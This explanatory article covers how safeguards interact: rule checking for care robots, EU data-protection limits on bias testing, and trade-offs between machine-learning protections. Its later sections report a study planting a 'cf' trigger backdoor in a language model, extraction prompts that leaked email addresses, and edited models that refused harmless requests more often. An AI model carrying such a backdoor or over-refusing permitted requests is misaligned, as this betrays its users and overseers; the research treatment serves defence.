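SLEEC-TK can also check a model of the robot's design against the rules. In the design where ALMI keeps fetching ingredients, the robot takes three minutes to abandon its task after the user falls. Another two minutes pass before she assents and it calls for help. The total of five minutes exceeds the four that the fall rule allows. The rules don't conflict with each other here, so checking them alone would not have revealed the problem.

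### What the checks found in nine systems

Feng and colleagues tried LEGOS-SLEEC on the rules for nine systems, including a robot that helps people dress, software that directs patients through emergency department triage, a self-driving car that gives way to emergency vehicles, and ALMI. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote the 233 rules in small teams, each with technical and non-technical members. They reviewed the rules by hand and agreed on them before running LEGOS-SLEEC.

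The software still found 20 conflicts, 8 redundancies, 38 insufficiencies and 2 cases of over-restrictiveness that the teams accepted as genuine. These add up to 68, although the paper's abstract gives a total of 62. The teams rejected another six warnings, all about insufficiency. Each analysis took less than a minute.

All 20 conflicts were situational. Each involved two or three rules and arose only when two or three of the 20 to 33 conditions the robot could check had particular values, so people in a meeting would miss them.

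These results are good evidence that safeguards interact, but they do not show that separation between disciplines causes the conflicts. The conflicts arose in mixed teams whose members had already discussed the rules. Feng and colleagues also point out that one person working alone can write conflicting rules. Disciplines that work together therefore still need to check the timing.

The teams usually responded to a fault by adding rules. Additions made up 60% of their rule changes and deletions 10%. The self-driving car team started with 19 rules and added 20 more. Each new rule can create another conflict, so the team has to repeat the checks after each round of repairs.

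The people who wrote the rules and judged the warnings were co-authors of the paper, although they worked separately from the people who built the software. The study had no comparison group using another method, and nobody knows how many faults the software missed. The strongest evidence in its favour is that it found conflicts the same people had overlooked when they reviewed the rules by hand. Participants said they would have preferred to use it while writing the rules, and they wanted it to suggest repairs. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), a paper on a later version of the tool, describes an editor in which people write rules, choose a check and see an explanation of any fault.

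### Enforcing the rules while the robot works

A consistent set of rules only protects people if the finished robot follows it. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) built a separate program that monitors the robot's situation, determines which rules apply and instructs the robot to respond as they require. They wrote nine rules for a robot that helps people with diabetes exercise and follow a diet in a rehabilitation centre.

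In 750 simulated situations, the program chose the expected response every time, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds, which is fast enough for conversations and exercise sessions. But the expected responses came from the same rules the program follows, so the test shows only that the program applies them correctly, not that they are good.

One of the nine rules shows the difference. It applies when a patient stops exercising, and it normally tells the robot to show the next exercise after a minute's rest. There are three exceptions, in this order:

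1. If the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages her.
2. If it has already encouraged her, it asks her how she wants to continue.
3. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

The program considers each exception only if all the earlier ones apply. A patient who hurts her knee and stops early therefore gets encouragement, and the test counts this as correct. De Sanctis and colleagues say that they chose this order to avoid unnecessary interruptions and that the robot's ordinary software should deal with severe problems. However, the enforcement program's instructions override tasks the robot has already planned, so the program could replace the ordinary software's decision to stop the session with an instruction to encourage the patient.

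Calinescu and colleagues seem to read exceptions differently. In their version of the language, the outermost exception that applies decides the response, even if earlier ones do not, so the robot would alert a nurse immediately. A team that checks its rules with one program and enforces them with another should first make sure both programs interpret "unless" the same way.

De Sanctis and colleagues asked four experts, all from fields related to computer science, to review the rules. The experts disagreed about a rule that stops the robot from sharing a patient's data without consent. One saw it as a legal requirement, while two saw it as respect for the patient's autonomy. A lawyer would have been better able to say what data protection law requires, and a physiotherapist might have objected to encouraging an injured patient.

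The researchers also demonstrated the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot, but that prototype did not yet handle time limits, so the demonstration could not show whether a robot would meet deadlines like those that cause ALMI's conflict.

### Conditions that are partly true

A SLEEC condition is normally either true or false, but people can be dressed or distressed to different degrees. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) apply fuzzy logic to the curtain rule, giving each condition a value between 0 and 1.

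In the example, the user assigns a score to each type of clothing. A top counts for 0.4, trousers or a skirt for 0.5, and a dress for 1. She sets a threshold of 0.8, above which she considers herself dressed. A top and trousers add up to 0.9, so the robot may open the curtains, while a sock and a hat fall far below the threshold. Users can therefore set different standards of modesty without rewriting the rule.

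The method combines the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature into one distress score. In the worked example, the score is 0.635, just above the threshold of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains even though the user is undressed.

Such a precise figure can make a poor proxy look reliable. For a 40-year-old, Assadi and Inverardi classify a heart rate of 90 to 153 beats per minute as medium and anything above 180 as high. These numbers match common exercise guidance, in which 180 is the estimated maximum heart rate at that age and 90 to 153 is the target range. A rate of 130 would be alarming in someone lying in bed, but the method would classify it as medium. Fever can also raise heart rate and temperature in a person who isn't upset. Assadi and Inverardi present the method as an illustration and did not test it with people.

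### Faults outside the rule book

The checks can only compare what people have written down. Software does not treat "open the door" and "close the door" as incompatible unless someone specifies this, so De Sanctis and colleagues had to add a statement that the robot must never do both. A home robot would need many such statements, such as one saying that it cannot stay beside someone who has fallen and fetch her a blanket from another room at the same time.

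The tests for insufficiency and over-restrictiveness also depend on someone listing what the robot must never do and what it must be able to do. In the 2024 evaluation, LEGOS-SLEEC found no over-restrictiveness in ALMI's 39 rules. Two years later, Calinescu and colleagues reported that the fall rule was over-restrictive because the robot could not call for help for an unresponsive person. The rule may have changed since the 2024 evaluation, or perhaps nobody had listed that ability then. A team that has used STPA can reduce the risk of omissions by taking the forbidden behaviour from its list of hazards.

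A rule may also fail because what the robot checks differs from the value the rule is meant to protect. ALMI's user might refuse a call because she does not want to bother her daughter, or because she has forgotten that she hit her head. The robot would record the same refusal in both cases. An ethicist or a nurse could ask whether she understood the question, but the software would treat her answer as final.

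Finally, the checks assume that the robot's sensors are right. Cruise's pull-over rule failed when the software misclassified a collision, and ALMI's fall rule could fail in a similar way. If a loud television stopped the robot from hearing the user's refusal, it might count her as unresponsive and call for help against her wishes. Repeated detections could be more dangerous. In Feng and colleagues' language, a rule applies each time its trigger occurs. If the fall detector reported the same person again every 30 seconds and she kept refusing, each report would start a new one-minute ban, so the ban would never end.

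## Checking legal duties against engineering and ethical aims

A robot's sensors may work better for some patients than for others. To find out, engineers have to compare error rates between groups, which can require sensitive data, such as who has a disability. Data protection law restricts the use of such data, so a legal duty to protect patients' privacy can stop engineers from checking whether a robot is safe for them.

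### A gap hidden by the average

Suppose the maker of the hospital's medicine delivery robot adds camera software that recognises people and slows the robot as it approaches them. In a test of 10,000 encounters in hospital corridors, the software misses 2.0% of people. The hospital's contract allows 2.5%, so the software passes. The engineers did not record who was using a wheelchair. If they had, they would have seen these results:

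| Group | Encounters | People missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on foot | 9,500 | 152 | 1.6% |
| Wheelchair users | 500 | 48 | 9.6% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 200 | 2.0% |

The software misses wheelchair users six times as often as people on foot, but they make up only 5% of encounters, so they barely affect the average. An update could even widen the gap while lowering the overall miss rate. If the miss rate fell to 1.0% for people on foot and rose to 15% for wheelchair users, the overall rate would drop to 1.7%. The protective stop might still prevent a collision, but wheelchair users would often have only that protection, while other people would have two.

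Leaving a sensitive characteristic out of the data does not make software fair. Van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, gives the example of a government office that looks for students who falsely claim to live away from home. Its software uses their age, type of education and distance from their parents' house. Any of these could be closely correlated with ethnicity, but the office cannot check without knowing the students' ethnicity.

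### The ban and its exception

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans using "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. EU law prohibits discrimination on six grounds, and van Bekkum points out that four of them are also special categories: disability, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. Age and gender are not, so the robot's maker could more easily compare men with women than compare wheelchair users with people on foot.

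One exception is explicit consent, but it is valid only if people can freely refuse, and a patient who depends on the hospital for care may not feel able to. Another, in Article 9(2)(g), covers substantial public interest, but only if an EU or national law provides for it with suitable safeguards. Van Bekkum knew of no national law that did so for bias testing.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 filled part of this gap. Article 10 requires providers, the organisations that develop AI systems and put them on the market, to examine the data behind "high-risk" systems for bias. Article 10(5) let those providers use sensitive data for this where strictly necessary. In 2023, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had told the developer of a dating app that it could and must change its algorithm to prevent discrimination. Van Bekkum notes that the Act did not give this developer the exception it needed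 to correct the bias, because dating apps are not high-risk.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, replaced Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a. This extends the exception to providers of other AI systems and to deployers, the organisations that use AI systems. The six conditions are essentially the same as before:

- No other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would work.
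- Technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- Nobody passes the data to another party.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The organisation records why it needed the data.

European data protection authorities recommended in January 2026 that such use still be allowed only when strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review. The final text keeps that requirement.

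Two of these conditions could obstruct engineers. Read strictly, the ban on sharing prevents a hospital that discovers the gap from sending the maker labelled images of the people the maker's software missed. The deletion rule prevents a maker that corrects the gap from rerunning the same test after the next update. The maker can keep the error rates, which identify nobody, but it has to collect new images to test again.

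The GDPR also requires an ordinary legal basis for using any personal data. Van Bekkum considers legal obligation the most plausible basis for providers who must examine their data for bias. But Article 4a creates no such obligation for deployers, so a private hospital that tests for bias voluntarily may have to rely on its "legitimate interests" instead. It would then have to let people object, and if many did, the sample might no longer represent its patients.

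### Four ways to run the test

Because of the first condition, an organisation has to consider other kinds of data before it uses the exception.

Engineers could generate synthetic pictures of wheelchair users in corridors, or ask colleagues who don't need wheelchairs to sit in them. Neither method records anyone's disability. However, van Bekkum notes that realistic synthetic data must be generated from a sample of real data, and that its legal status needs more study. A colleague in a borrowed wheelchair may also look different from a patient with a blanket over her knees and an oxygen bottle behind her. Testing with colleagues would find a gap caused by the wheelchair itself, but it is less useful for characteristics that nobody can imitate.

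Volunteers can give valid consent if the maker recruits them through, say, a disability organisation rather than from the hospital's own patients. The test needs enough of them to measure the miss rate reliably. With 50 encounters, the software in the example would miss about five wheelchair users, but the count could easily be anywhere from one to nine by chance. With 500 encounters, it would miss about 48, and the measured rate would usually fall between 7% and 12%. Filming people at random would take about 10,000 encounters to include 500 wheelchair users, so recruiting them directly requires filming far fewer people. The main weakness is that volunteers may be healthier and more alert than patients.

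A trusted third party that already holds the data could also help. Van Bekkum mentions national statistics offices. For the robot, a rehabilitation clinic could run the software on its own recordings and report only the error rates. The maker would learn that a gap exists without seeing any patients, but it would not see the images that might explain it. The clinic would also need legal permission to reuse its recordings.

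The legal exception lets engineers use real images from the corridors where the robot will work, which makes it the best way to find the cause of a gap but also the most intrusive. For wheelchair users, the maker should probably start with volunteers and colleagues sitting in wheelchairs, then ask a clinic to check the results on patients. The exception matters more for characteristics that engineers cannot stage and that few people want to disclose.

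### Finding the conflict before the design is fixed

The safeguard table from the team's first session lists what each safeguard assumes, but not the tests that would check those assumptions. The team can add a row for each test, showing what data it needs, who will see that data and how long they will keep it. A lawyer then names the provision that restricts the test, along with any exception.

The team should do this before it records anything. The delivery robot deletes its camera images after an hour, so engineers who decide six months later to compare groups will have nothing to label. Starting early also lets the hospital specify in the contract who will run the test and which results the maker must share.

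The lawyer should name the exact provision, because engineers who hear only that "privacy law doesn't allow it" may abandon a test they could have run with volunteers. Working in separate disciplines could do real harm here. The EU's legislators plainly knew about the conflict, since they wrote an exception for it, and they accepted the restriction as a trade-off. Within a project, though, the restriction becomes a side effect if nobody notices that a test is missing.

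### Several laws for one robot

A company that sells robots in the EU has to comply with laws on machinery, AI, product liability and data protection. As of October 2026, the main dates are these:

| Law | What it governs | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Video and other personal data | Since May 2018 |
| Machinery Directive of 2006 | Safe design of the machine | Until 20 January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation of 2023 | Safe design, with AI requirements to follow | From 20 January 2027; AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
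| AI Act, listed high-risk uses such as managing workers | Data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and other duties | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | The same duties | From 2 August 2028 |
| Product Liability Directive of 2024 | Compensation for harm from defective products | Products put on the market after 9 December 2026; a 1985 directive covers earlier ones |

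These laws overlap, and some of their requirements conflict. Under the new liability directive, a court can order a maker to disclose evidence about its product, so the maker has a reason to keep test recordings. But Article 4a requires the maker to delete sensitive recordings. The maker can reduce the conflict by keeping the test method, the error rates and its written reasons for using the data.

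The law that applies to software may depend on how its maker describes it. The Omnibus's definition of a "safety component" excludes AI used solely for the non-safety aspects of convenience or efficiency, but includes any AI whose failure would endanger health. A maker might call its delivery scheduling software an efficiency tool. But the hospital's STPA analysis lists late medicine as a hazard, so a lawyer who sees that list has a reason to question the description. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, warns in *The AI Omnibus* (2026) that companies could present systems with serious effects as optimisation tools.

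The AI Act's transition rules could also discourage repairs. If a high-risk system is on the market before the new duties start, the provider can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Suppose a robot that counts as a medical device goes on sale in July 2028, and its maker discovers the wheelchair gap that September. Redesigning the detector could make the robot subject to all the new duties, so the maker would have a reason to delay, though medical device law may still force it to act.

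### When the wording and the purpose differ

The Omnibus may also have created a gap in its own exception. The AI Act divides product laws into two lists. Its high-risk duties apply directly to products on the first list, such as medical devices. Only a few of its articles apply to products on the second, and the sectoral laws are meant to contain matching requirements. The European Union moved machinery to the second list to avoid overlapping rules, and told the European Commission to add such requirements for AI to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028.

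Article 4a is not among the few articles that apply to high-risk AI in products on the second list. On a literal reading, a maker could therefore use the exception to test a robot's voice assistant for bias, but not to test a person detector that counts as a high-risk safety component. By August 2028, the maker might legally have to check the detector for bias without clear permission to use the data needed for the check. The Commission could try to fix this in the new machinery requirements, but it is unclear whether a list of safety requirements can authorise the use of sensitive data.

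In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey research on designing AI systems to follow legal rules and methods. They treat the method of interpretation as a design choice, such as whether to interpret a rule by its wording (textualism) or its purpose (purposivism). They deliberately avoid choosing between legal theories.

A textualist would probably conclude that the exception does not cover the detector. A purposivist could answer that the Omnibus describes bias correction as a way to protect people, and that someone the robot fails to see needs protection. But looking at purpose doesn't automatically favour the engineers, because the GDPR has a purpose too, and van Bekkum shows that the EU's highest court applies a strict necessity test to limits on data protection. Until a regulator or court settles the question, the maker can test with volunteers,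 whose consent does not depend on Article 4a.

Teams can also obey a rule while still defeating its purpose. The robot's maker could delete every reference to disability to protect privacy, meet the contract's 2.5% limit, and still sell a robot that often fails to detect wheelchair users. Kolt and colleagues describe compliance with law as a "lower bound", meaning that to be safe and ethical, a system may need to do more than the law requires.

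### Physical safety and psychological harm

In June 1989, the European Community adopted two directives within days of each other. One, a trade law, set safety requirements for machinery so that manufacturers could sell the same machine in every member state. The other, a social law, made employers responsible for workers' health and safety in every aspect of their work. Psychological harm at work fell mainly under the social law.

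The disciplines have never been completely separate. Machinery law requires manufacturers to reduce operators' psychological stress, and the 2023 regulation also mentions stress caused by interacting with a machine. The new liability directive covers medically recognised psychological damage. But technical standards give much more detail on collisions than on psychological harm, probably partly because manufacturers can measure a robot's speed and stopping distance before they sell it, while a patient's fear of the robot depends on the ward and the time of night.

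A warehouse robot, for example, could keep a safe distance from a worker while setting a pace that exhausts him. It would still pass the manufacturer's collision tests. EDRi argues that machinery law was not designed for risks such as bias, surveillance and the monitoring of workers, and that moving AI in machines out of the AI Act's general rules makes these risks easier to miss. The Omnibus does require a consistent level of protection, but the outcome depends largely on what the Commission writes by 2028.

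Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, criticised a similar division in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers of models with many uses comply with the AI Act. Separate working groups handled technical and non-technical questions, and Dobbe argued that the draft was split in the same way. A company might then limit what a model can do and separately train its staff, without checking whether the staff rely on abilities the limit removed. Dobbe recommended designing measures across the whole system, including the people who use it.

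The final code, published in July 2025, puts technical protections and organisational duties, such as assigning responsibility for risks, in one chapter on safety and security. This partly answers the criticism, but the two remain separate commitments, and a shared chapter does not guarantee that anyone checks how they affect each other. Dobbe's evidence was also limited, as the policy brief identifies the division between the groups but no specific hazard they overlooked because of it.

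### The case for legal limits on design

Patients recorded by a design team usually have no say in its decisions, and a team with a deadline can easily persuade itself that its own test justifies filming them. The team may find data protection law frustrating, but the law gives patients some protection that the team cannot remove.

EDRi and its partners oppose the wider exception in Article 4a for this reason. They fear it will make the use of sensitive data routine in AI development, and they point to research showing that AI tools can identify people even after codes have replaced their names. They also note that systems outside the high-risk category face few other duties under the AI Act, so regulators will find it harder to detect misuse of the data. Their statement is a campaigning document, but the concern is reasonable because correcting a detector does not undo a leak of medical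 information.

Kolt and colleagues also argue from legitimacy. In a democracy, laws should come from a public, accountable process, whereas companies write most of the rules that AI systems currently follow. Lawmaking often falls short of this ideal. EDRi, for example, describes heavy pressure from industry and the German government to change the machinery rules.

Legal limits can also harm people outside the design team. The wheelchair user whom the robot hits had no say in the design either, and she may be the same person whose medical data the law protects. The team should therefore treat the limit as fixed and look for a test that respects it, since one of the four remedies will often work. If none does, the maker can take its evidence to a regulator or lawmakers, who may change the rules. In July 2026, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that a separate proposal to amend the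 GDPR was still going through the EU's legislative process.

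## Checking protections inside a machine-learning model

Suppose the delivery robot's person detector misses wheelchair users much more often than people on foot, and the maker retrains it to narrow that gap. The new detector may be easier to fool with an altered image. It may also reveal more about the people whose pictures were used to train it, including the wheelchair users the maker wanted to protect. Measuring the miss rates again would not show either change.

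These side effects arise inside the model, so the hospital would not find them by mapping its wards or checking its written rules. The protections mostly come from computer science, but separate teams may still handle security, privacy and fairness.

### Four protections and their risks

Adversarial training protects against evasion, in which someone alters an input slightly so that the model gets it wrong. For example, a printed pattern on a coat might stop the robot from recognising the person wearing it. Engineers create altered images that fool the model, then train it to give the right answers for them.

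Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the finished model, usually by capping each record's influence during training and adding random noise. A number called epsilon (ε) describes the strength of the protection. Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance for exceptions. That factor is 2.7 when epsilon is 1 and nearly 3,000 when it is 8, so a smaller epsilon gives stronger privacy.

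Differential privacy addresses risks such as membership inference, which means working out whether a person's record was in the training data. A model often responds differently to records it was trained on, for instance with more confidence. If the maker trained its detector on pictures from a rehabilitation clinic, an attacker who can tell that a woman's picture was among them learns that she was probably a patient there.

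Group fairness constraints push a model to treat groups more equally, for instance by penalising it during training when its error rates differ between them. Explanations are extra information released with a model's answer, such as which parts of an image most influenced it. They leave the model unchanged but can help people notice that it relies on something it shouldn't, such as a person's race.

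*SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) surveys research on how such protections affect risks they were not designed for. The table lists some of the harmful effects.

| Protection | Risk it addresses | Other risks it can increase |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Evasion | Membership inference; unequal accuracy between classes |
| Differential privacy | Membership inference; reconstruction of training records | Evasion; unequal accuracy between majority and minority groups |
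| Group fairness constraints | Discrimination | Membership inference; evasion |
| Explanations | Undetected discrimination | Membership inference; theft of the model by copying its behaviour |

Some effects are helpful. Fairness constraints, for example, can make it harder to infer someone's race or sex from the model's answers.

### Overfitting and memorisation

Duddu and colleagues conjecture that overfitting and memorisation underlie these interactions. A protection changes how much the model overfits or memorises, or depends on the model doing so, and many attacks exploit the same properties.

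A model overfits if it does well on its training data but worse on new data. The measure is:

*overfitting = average loss on new data − average loss on training data*

Duddu and colleagues use the gap in accuracy rather than the gap in loss, which is a penalty for wrong answers. A detector that gets 99% of its training images right and 91% of new ones has a gap of 8 percentage points.

Memorisation concerns a single record. Engineers train the model many times with the record and many times without it, then compare how often it classifies that record correctly:

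*memorisation of record i = P(correct on i, when trained with i) − P(correct on i, when trained without i)*

Suppose one training picture shows a patient lying almost flat in a reclining wheelchair. If 95% of the detectors trained with that picture recognise her, but only 20% of those trained without it do, the memorisation score is 0.75. A picture of a nurse walking down a corridor would score close to 0, because the model can learn the same thing from thousands of similar pictures. Membership inference therefore identifies unusual people most easily, even in a model that overfits very little on average.

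The framework lists factors that influence these two properties, such as the size of the training set and the model's capacity (its number of adjustable parameters). It records whether each factor rises or falls as a protection becomes more effective, and as a risk becomes greater. To make a prediction, an engineer looks for factors that a protection and a risk share. The risk should increase if a shared factor moves in the same direction for both, and decrease if it moves in opposite directions.

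The repaired wheelchair detector is a simple case because group fairness and evasion share only one factor, the distance between training records and the decision boundary, where the model switches from one answer to another. Fairness constraints tend to shorten that distance because the model memorises some records from minority groups. A shorter distance makes evasion easier, since a smaller alteration is enough to push an image across the boundary. Under the framework, a fairer model should therefore be easier to fool, and the research in the survey supports this.

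### When the factors disagree

Adversarial training and membership inference share six factors, and they point in different directions.

| Shared factor | More effective adversarial training goes with | Membership inference is easier with | Suggested effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the training set | A larger set | A smaller set | Less |
| Number of rare classes | Fewer | More | Less |
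| Reliance on stable features, such as a wheelchair's shape rather than the floor behind it | More reliance | Less reliance | Less |
| Distance of training records from the decision boundary | A longer distance | A shorter distance | Less |
| Difference between the model's responses to training records and to other records | A larger difference | A larger difference | More |
| Model capacity | A larger capacity | A larger capacity | More |

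Four factors suggest that adversarial training lowers the risk of membership inference, and two suggest the opposite. The research found that adversarial training makes membership inference easier, so counting the factors on each side would have given the wrong answer.

For such cases, Duddu and colleagues advise using expert knowledge to identify the dominant factor, then running an experiment to see whether the others matter. They give priority to the factors that attacks exploit directly. Most inference attacks depend on differences in the model's responses, so the fifth row outweighs the others and the predicted result is more risk. They also note that some factors stay constant when an engineer adds a protection. For example, adversarial training may work better with a larger training set, but adding it does not make the training set larger.

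This reasoning is sensible, but someone could choose the dominant factor after seeing the result. The framework agreed with the surveyed research in most cases, which is weaker evidence than it sounds because much of the framework came from the same research. Predictions about untested combinations would test the framework better.

### Two new predictions

Duddu and colleagues tested two such predictions, which they chose because they already had the necessary software. Both experiments used US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

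The framework predicted that group fairness would make it harder to reconstruct a person's record from the model's answers. Fairness and reconstruction both depend on how differently the model responds to different groups, and fairness constraints reduce that difference. The framework also predicted that the benefit would disappear if each record had many attributes, because such records are hard to reconstruct anyway.

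To make the model fairer, the researchers trained it against a second network that tried to guess each person's race and sex from the model's answers. With ten attributes per record, this weakened the attack, raising its reconstruction error from 0.85 to 0.95. With 20 or 30 attributes, the fairness constraint made almost no difference. Both parts of the prediction were correct, though with ten attributes the fairer model's accuracy fell from 84% to 78%.

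The other prediction was that explanations would reveal properties of the whole training set, such as the proportion of women in it. An attacker who saw only the explanations tried to tell whether women made up half of the training data or some other share. For most shares tested, the attacker did better than the 50% expected from guessing. When the other share was 10%, the attacker was right 70–74% of the time against the largest model, depending on the type of explanation, and 48–53% against the smallest. This fits the idea that larger models memorise more.

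The evidence on the number of attributes is less clear. Against the largest model, the attacker's accuracy fell from 65–81% with 15 attributes to 50–60% with 35, as predicted. But the parameter counts show that the 70–74% result came from models with all 42 attributes, so accuracy went back up. The experiment compared the attack with guessing, not with an attack that used the model's ordinary answers, so it shows that explanations leak information but not how much they add to what an attacker could learn from those answers.

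### Measuring the effects with Amulet

In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) present a software library for measuring how a protection affects other risks. They have since extended it to language models.

One of their experiments tested whether adversarial training makes it easier for an attacker to infer a person's race or sex. On census data, the attacker's accuracy rose by about two percentage points, which the researchers considered negligible. On photographs of faces, accuracy for race rose from 67% to 72% at one setting, but the result varied widely between runs and the training had barely made the model robust. The researchers drew no firm conclusion.

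They also found that stronger adversarial training often produced models that were easier to copy. However, this experiment compared only different strengths of adversarial training, and they copied unprotected models in a separate one. On census data, the copy agreed with the unprotected model 99.1% of the time, more often than copies agreed with protected models at any setting of adversarial training. On the face photographs, the copy agreed with the unprotected model 94.6% of the time, compared with 88–91% for protected models at the three weaker settings and 99.7% at the strongest, where the protected model's own accuracy had fallen to 66%. It is therefore unclear whether a model with adversarial training is easier to copy than one without.

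The backdoor experiment gave clearer results. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker teaches a model by tampering with its training data, such as "ignore anyone wearing this sticker". Waheed and colleagues planted one in Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about three billion parameters, while training it to classify the sentiment of short texts. They inserted the meaningless word "cf" into some of the 67,349 training records and gave those records the label the attacker wanted. They measured how often "cf" made the model give that label.

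| Records with the backdoor | Attack success, ordinary training | With differential privacy, ε = 8 | With differential privacy, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | Almost 100% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Differential privacy was not designed to stop backdoors, but it blocked this one almost completely when the attacker had altered 67 records. It made almost no difference when the attacker had altered 3,367. The method limits the influence of each record, but thousands of altered records can still push the model in the same direction. An engineer who tested only one of these attack sizes would conclude either that differential privacy solves the problem or that it is useless.

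Privacy also reduced the model's ordinary accuracy, by up to 2.0 percentage points at an epsilon of 8 and 7.6 points at an epsilon of 1. A filter designed to counter backdoors, which deletes words that look out of place, did better against large attacks. It kept the attack's success rate at about 7–8% however many records the attacker had altered, and reduced accuracy by about two points.

### Several protections in one model

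Amulet cannot yet test two protections that both operate during training, such as adversarial training and differential privacy. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for testing combinations of protections. The researchers started with 35 published protections but could use only 11, partly because many had no public code or had code that no longer ran. They tested more than 700 combinations of those 11 on a small image classifier.

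The results agreed with at least one earlier paper on 13 of 15 pairs of protections, including a conflict between adversarial training and differential privacy. Results for three pairs contradicted earlier claims. One earlier prediction, that adversarial training and explanations would work well together, failed mainly because the explanations became less accurate. The experiments used different types of explanation, models and images, so both results could be right for their own settings.

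The order of the protections mattered too. Some companies add a watermark to a model to prove ownership, often by including specially marked records in the training data. Another protection removes unusual records because they might be poisoned. When Sharma and colleagues swapped the order of these steps, the watermark's detection rate changed by more than 5% in some combinations. Removing unusual records after adding the watermark could delete the marked ones. A security team and a data-cleaning team could easily cause this conflict without knowing it, and a schedule of who changes the data and when might be enough to prevent it.

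Some of the conflicts may come more from the training algorithms than from the protections themselves. Each protection kept the algorithm its inventors had chosen, and Sharma and colleagues counted a conflict if two different algorithms worked badly together. An engineer might fix such a conflict by adjusting the training.

### Language models and dialect

Hospitals may want a robot that talks, which means adding a language model. Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, examined 32 language models that researchers had modified to reduce one of three risks (harmful content, bias or loss of privacy). They made 166 comparisons to check for changes in other risks, which had increased by a statistically significant amount in 83 and decreased in 45. Chance alone would produce only about eight significant results. Some of the changes were small.

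Attempts to reduce bias were especially likely to weaken privacy. In the models that Meng and colleagues modified themselves, this happened in 14 of 17 comparisons. Privacy protections had a more mixed effect on bias. The same method could raise a risk in one model and lower it in another, so a test result from one model may not hold for the next.

Simple tests missed some of the damage. After one model was trained to forget harmful knowledge, it refused direct requests for private information as often as before. But when researchers used prompts designed to extract email addresses from its training data, it leaked them 60% more often than the original model.

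Any retraining can change a model, so in four cases the researchers trained the original model on maths problems instead. The risk fell in two cases and rose less in the other two. The protection therefore seems to have caused most of the increase, at least in those four cases.

The study excluded content filters, which are separate programs that block a language model's inputs or answers. A filter could mistake a minority dialect for abuse. The robot might then refuse a patient who asks for help in African American English but call a nurse for someone who makes the same request in standard American English.

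Research cited by Meng and colleagues measured a related bias in language models. When the same content was expressed in African American English rather than standard American English, the models rated the speaker as less employable and associated the speaker more with crime. This does not show how often a filter blocks either group, but many filters are themselves language models and could be tested the same way. The hospital could write each harmless request in both dialects and compare how often the filter blocks each version.

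A protection against bias can also make a model refuse more requests. Meng and colleagues tested two models that other researchers had edited to remove stereotypes, and found that the edited models refused harmless requests 16% and 20% more often than the originals. The results do not show who would be affected. If the extra refusals mainly affected speakers of one dialect, the edit would harm people it was supposed to help.

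### Ways to reduce the conflicts

Better training data is probably the most promising fix for the wheelchair detector. If the maker adds pictures of many different wheelchair users, each picture becomes less unusual, so the model is less likely to memorise it. Collecting more pictures from the corridors may not work. In research surveyed by Duddu and colleagues, the membership risk from a fairness constraint grew with the training set when the minority's share stayed the same. The maker should therefore increase the proportion of wheelchair users, provided it has a legal basis for using the pictures.

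Engineers can also use a smaller model, remove redundant attributes or change the training settings, but each choice can have drawbacks. For example, a smaller model may memorise less, although adversarial training works better with a large one.

Meng and colleagues tried a more targeted method. They looked for neurons, the small computing units inside a model, that lowered one risk and raised another when they became more active. They then kept the settings of those neurons fixed while training the rest of the model. In one case, the model did not refuse 37% of harmful requests before privacy training and 50% after it. With 83 neurons kept fixed during the training, the share was 42%.

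In five cases, freezing reversed between 35% and 196% of the increase in risk (above 100% means the risk fell below its original level). The models still met their original protection targets. But the researchers selected these cases, and the results cover only the risk that had increased, so freezing might have increased a third risk.

### What has been proved

Most of the conflicts in this research were measured on particular models, and a better method might remove them, but a few have been proved mathematically. Duddu and colleagues cite proofs that a model cannot achieve both group fairness and differential privacy. The proofs presumably concern only models accurate enough to be useful, because a model that gives everyone the same answer achieves both: it treats all groups alike and reveals nobody's record. Researchers have found compromises between fairness and privacy, but these reduce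 accuracy.

Differential privacy provably limits membership inference if the training records are independent. But a robot's camera may take hundreds of pictures of the same patient. Protecting each picture separately does not give the patient the same guarantee, so engineers should treat all of a patient's pictures as one record.

Proofs can also guarantee much less protection than an experiment shows. Waheed and colleagues cite a theorem about attackers who tamper with the training data of a differentially private model. To make the attack ten times more successful by the theorem's measure, an attacker must alter at least ln(10)/ε records, which is only three when ε is 1. In the Llama experiment, differential privacy stopped an attack that used 67 altered records. The experiment showed this extra protection for that model and that attack, so an engineer cannot assume that it will carry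 over to a robot.

### From classifiers to robots

Most of this research used classifiers that sort small images or table rows into a few categories. A robot's person detector also learns from images, so it could memorise unusual people in the same way. The direction of an effect may therefore be a useful warning, but its size is unlikely to carry over to such a detector. Waheed and colleagues found that even the direction could change with the dataset, model and settings.

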